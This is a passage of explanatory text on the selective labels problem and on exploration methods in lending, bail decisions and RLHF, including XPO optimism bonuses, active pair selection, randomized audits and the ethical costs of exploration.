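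In one of their simulations, two separate ranges of scores were worth accepting, and lenders with fixed cutoffs never discovered the lower one. The researchers also simulated release decisions over 200 rounds, using records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but after round 100 the randomized policies were ahead, even with all the earlier mistakes counted, and their release rates for white and non-white people were more similar. The records probably had selective labels of their own, so the simulation shows how the methods learn but not how well they would work in a real court.

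### What one exploratory loan is worth

In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Dennis Wei (2020) asks how long a lender should keep exploring when its mistakes cost it money. He considers a single group of applicants with identical files.

Suppose the lender gains $400 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when one defaults, so it breaks even if 60% repay. It estimates that 50% of the group would repay, but gives this estimate only as much weight as evidence from two loans.

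The next loan loses $100 on average. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to one in three and the lender stops. If the borrower repays, the estimate rises to two in three, and each later loan earns about $67 on average. Repayment happens half the time, so this loan is worth about $33 on average for every later applicant from the group, and it pays for itself if there are more than three. If applicants keep coming forever and the lender values each successive loan 1% less than the one before, this loan brings in about $3,300 on average. The true value is higher, because the lender can still stop later if too many people default.

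An estimate of 50% is less encouraging if it comes from more loans:

| Loans behind the 50% estimate | Estimate after one more repayment | Repayments in a row needed to pass 60% | Chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 3 | 16% |
| 20 | 52% | 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 26 | less than one in a million |

Wei proves that, under the best policy, the lowest estimate at which the lender should continue starts below the break-even rate and rises toward it as labels accumulate. Wei's later paper, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), extends this to applicants who differ. With a limited number of kinds of applicant, the lender applies a separate threshold to each. Otherwise a classifier provides the estimates, and refitting it to random resamples of the data shows how uncertain they are.

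This policy involves no randomness. The lender accepts everyone in the group until it stops, and then learns nothing more about them. A run of bad luck can therefore shut out a good group permanently, and a lender that discounts future profits should take that risk. But if the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, Wei finds that it should always give applicants some chance of acceptance, as Kilbertus and colleagues recommend.

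### Why random sampling rarely finds new responses

Random acceptance is harder to apply to language models because random strings of tokens are almost always gibberish. Sampling from the policy produces sensible text, but mostly of the kinds the policy already favors, so collecting new labels each round may not be enough to find a better response.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how slow this can be. In their example, a prompt has two possible responses, and the starting policy rarely gives the better one. The developer uses online DPO, which collects a new comparison of the policy's own responses in each round. There is a substantial chance that the policy is still clearly worse than the best one after

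½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds.

This is about 134,000 rounds with β = 0.01 and 36 billion with β = 0.005. A weak KL penalty would let training make the better response common, but only after a rater has seen it.

### Optimism bonuses

Xie and colleagues' method, called XPO, adds one term to DPO. In each round, a rater compares a response from the latest policy with one from the starting policy. Training then minimizes

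DPO loss + α × (sum of log π(ỹ | x) over past comparisons),

where ỹ is the starting policy's response in each comparison and α sets the strength of the bonus. The new term lowers the probability of responses that the starting policy already gives, so other responses become more likely.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the data compared only A with B, so DPO couldn't distinguish the starting policy from one that almost always gave C. Suppose the starting policy gives C, but very rarely. If the probabilities of A and B both fall from about 50% to 5%, the DPO loss stays the same, but log π falls by 2.3 for each past comparison, so the bonus favors the shift to C. That shift would be dangerous in offline training, but here a rater soon compares C with A or B. If C is bad, the new labels lower its score.

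Xie and colleagues prove that after T comparisons, the best policy found falls short of the optimal one by at most about

(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(Q × log N / T),

leaving out a constant and factors that grow slowly with T. R is the range of the rewards, N is the number of policies training can choose from, and V limits the size of the scores that these policies imply. Q measures how well a single, ideally chosen source of responses could cover everything those policies might produce. In the example with two responses, Q is at most 2, however rarely the starting policy gives the better one. XPO therefore avoids the exponential delay. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that training finds the exact minimum, which is hard with a neural network.

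The researchers tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 29.4% with XPO and 27.3% with DPO without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2% with XPO and 24.9% with DPO. The researchers warn that results can vary by three or four points between random seeds, so these gains could be due to chance.

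Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the usual theory behind such bonuses. It rewards a reward model for making the best achievable KL-penalized score high. They prove that this has no effect on the policy under the usual KL penalty, and that under some other penalties it pulls the policy back toward the starting policy. Practical methods such as XPO escape the problem because they use approximations. Li and colleagues propose a corrected bonus and compared three versions of it with earlier methods. The table shows how often each trained model beat the model it started from, according to a reward model:

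| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| Corrected bonus | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

These differences are small. The bonus helped more on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. The researchers trained each model on 12,000 of these problems, then gave it 16 attempts at each new problem from three benchmarks. The average share of problems with at least one correct answer was 56.9% with DPO and about 62% with the bonus. The test shows that exploration can find rare good answers, but it doesn't show how human raters would judge them, because a program labeled the training answers as right or wrong.

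*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that bonuses are unnecessary. Its method also compares the latest policy's responses with the starting policy's, but trains on the estimated preferences without adding a bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy is at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the starting policy to give any particular response, so ordinary sampling eventually covers the responses that matter. The policy's total shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the bound on that shortfall also contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01. The result is therefore compatible with that of Xie and colleagues, since ordinary sampling works well under a strong penalty and exploration has much more room to help under a weak one.

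Work on better bonuses and sampling rules continues. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a sampling scheme whose bound has no exponential factors. Zhang's *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses past comparisons to decide where a bonus is needed, and reports consistent improvements over strong competing methods.

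A developer can use both optimism and its opposite, the pessimistic scoring described in the previous section. It makes sense to raise the scores of uncertain responses for a policy that collects labels, because raters will soon correct the mistakes, and to lower them for a policy that is about to go to users.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also leave the policy's training unchanged and choose more informative pairs to label. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses to each prompt and score them with 100 small networks attached to the reward model. They request a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions differ most. The method doesn't favor a pair that all 100 networks give even odds, because the two responses may be equally good. For one question about the sentiment of a text, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral," and the least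 informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels collected from the starting policy. Part of the gain came from updating the policy throughout, which also helped without selecting pairs. The researchers predict a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. A large reward model simulated the raters. Every candidate response came from the current policy, so the method still couldn't select one that the policy never produced.

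*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from a different selection rule, which picks the prompts for which the policy's responses are most varied, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied score. In tests on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, the rule didn't consistently improve win rates over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It seemed to protect one fragile model, Gemma 2B, from collapse. With random pairs, this model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, because some runs failed badly, while with selected pairs it barely changed. Asghari and colleagues select pairs by disagreement instead of by difference in score, so the study doesn't refute their results, but it shows that active selection isn't always worth the extra time.

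Other models can supply responses that the current policy would never give. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 models from 12 families answer each prompt, and an AI judge compares two of the answers. The best selection rules favored pairs that might differ greatly in quality, and did better than choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty. The resulting data matched or beat data from existing methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. XPO's guarantee also holds when the second response comes from any fixed source, which could in principle be another model or a person.

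### Randomized audits

Exploration deliberately favors some cases, so its raw results don't show how well a model works overall. A *randomized audit* instead labels a fixed share of cases at random, regardless of the model's score. For example, Monedo approved nearly 2,000 loans at random, enough to estimate the rate of bad loans to within about two percentage points.

A lender may need far fewer. The lender in the running example already knows the outcomes of the 60% of applicants it accepts, so it needs to audit only the 40% it rejects. To estimate the overall rate to within three percentage points, it needs the rejected group's rate to within 7.5 points, because that group makes up 40% of applicants. For a default rate p and a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, the sample size is

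n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.075² ≈ 164.

With 164 loans to randomly chosen rejected applicants, the lender would expect about 66 defaults and would estimate the overall default rate at 22%, give or take three percentage points. This would reveal the bias in its records, which show 10%, and 164 loans would be enough even with a million applicants. But the lender would need about as many more loans for each separate group it wanted to measure this precisely.

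Kilbertus and colleagues note that the lender could accept every n-th applicant instead of choosing at random. This is simpler to run, but applicants or staff might learn the pattern and exploit it.

A chatbot developer could send randomly chosen responses to paid raters, whether or not users reacted to them. In the earlier example, 90% of users approved of a technical explanation and 60% approved of a warm farewell, but the farewell received more reactions. If the raters had the same standards as the users and rated 100 responses of each kind, their approval rate would be 30 percentage points higher for the explanations, give or take 11.

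Asking randomly chosen users is less reliable because they can ignore the question. If a developer asks 1,000 users, and 320 of the 400 who answer approve, the approval rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Raters who have to judge every response avoid this problem, though their preferences may differ from those of users.

A random audit can miss rare failures, such as answers with invented quotations. To search for them among high-scoring responses, a developer can give those responses a larger, known chance of entering the audit, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

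### Who bears the cost of exploration

If the lender gains $200 from each borrower who repays and loses $800 from each one who defaults, the audit of 164 rejected applicants would cost it about $33,000. The 66 people who default would also end up with worse credit records. The other 98 would get loans they could repay but would otherwise have been refused. Smaller loans would limit the damage, but might not show how people would handle larger ones.

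Kilbertus et al. and Wei assign zero value to a rejection because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, although Wei notes that rejection probably harms the applicant. Counting this harm would justify more exploration than the lender's profit alone does.

In bail decisions, random release can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as victims of crimes committed by the defendants released. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by a coin flip unethical. A court would never need to jail anyone at random, because only release produces a label. It could also limit random release to defendants near the cutoff and exclude those charged with violence. But it would then learn nothing about the defendants it excluded, and labels near the cutoff may already be available without an experiment because some judges release defendants whom others would jail.

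In medicine, the risk depends on the test. Offering randomly chosen patients an ECG is much easier to defend than offering them catheterization, which is invasive. Patients can also consent to a study, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would bring back the selection problem.

Exploration can be safer in RLHF because paid raters can judge an exploratory response before any user relies on it. At three minutes per comparison, a tenfold reduction from 200,000 labels to 20,000 would cut the work from 10,000 hours to 1,000, if that reduction held for real raters. But raters can't always tell whether advice would have worked, and some exploratory responses may be disturbing to read.

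Live users can provide evidence that raters can't, such as whether code stays in their project. Trying unfamiliar responses on them is reasonable when mistakes do little harm. Cursor could show a small random share of the code suggestions that its model would normally hold back, since a bad one would distract a programmer only for a moment. An experimental answer about a drug dose could injure someone, so it should go to a qualified rater instead.
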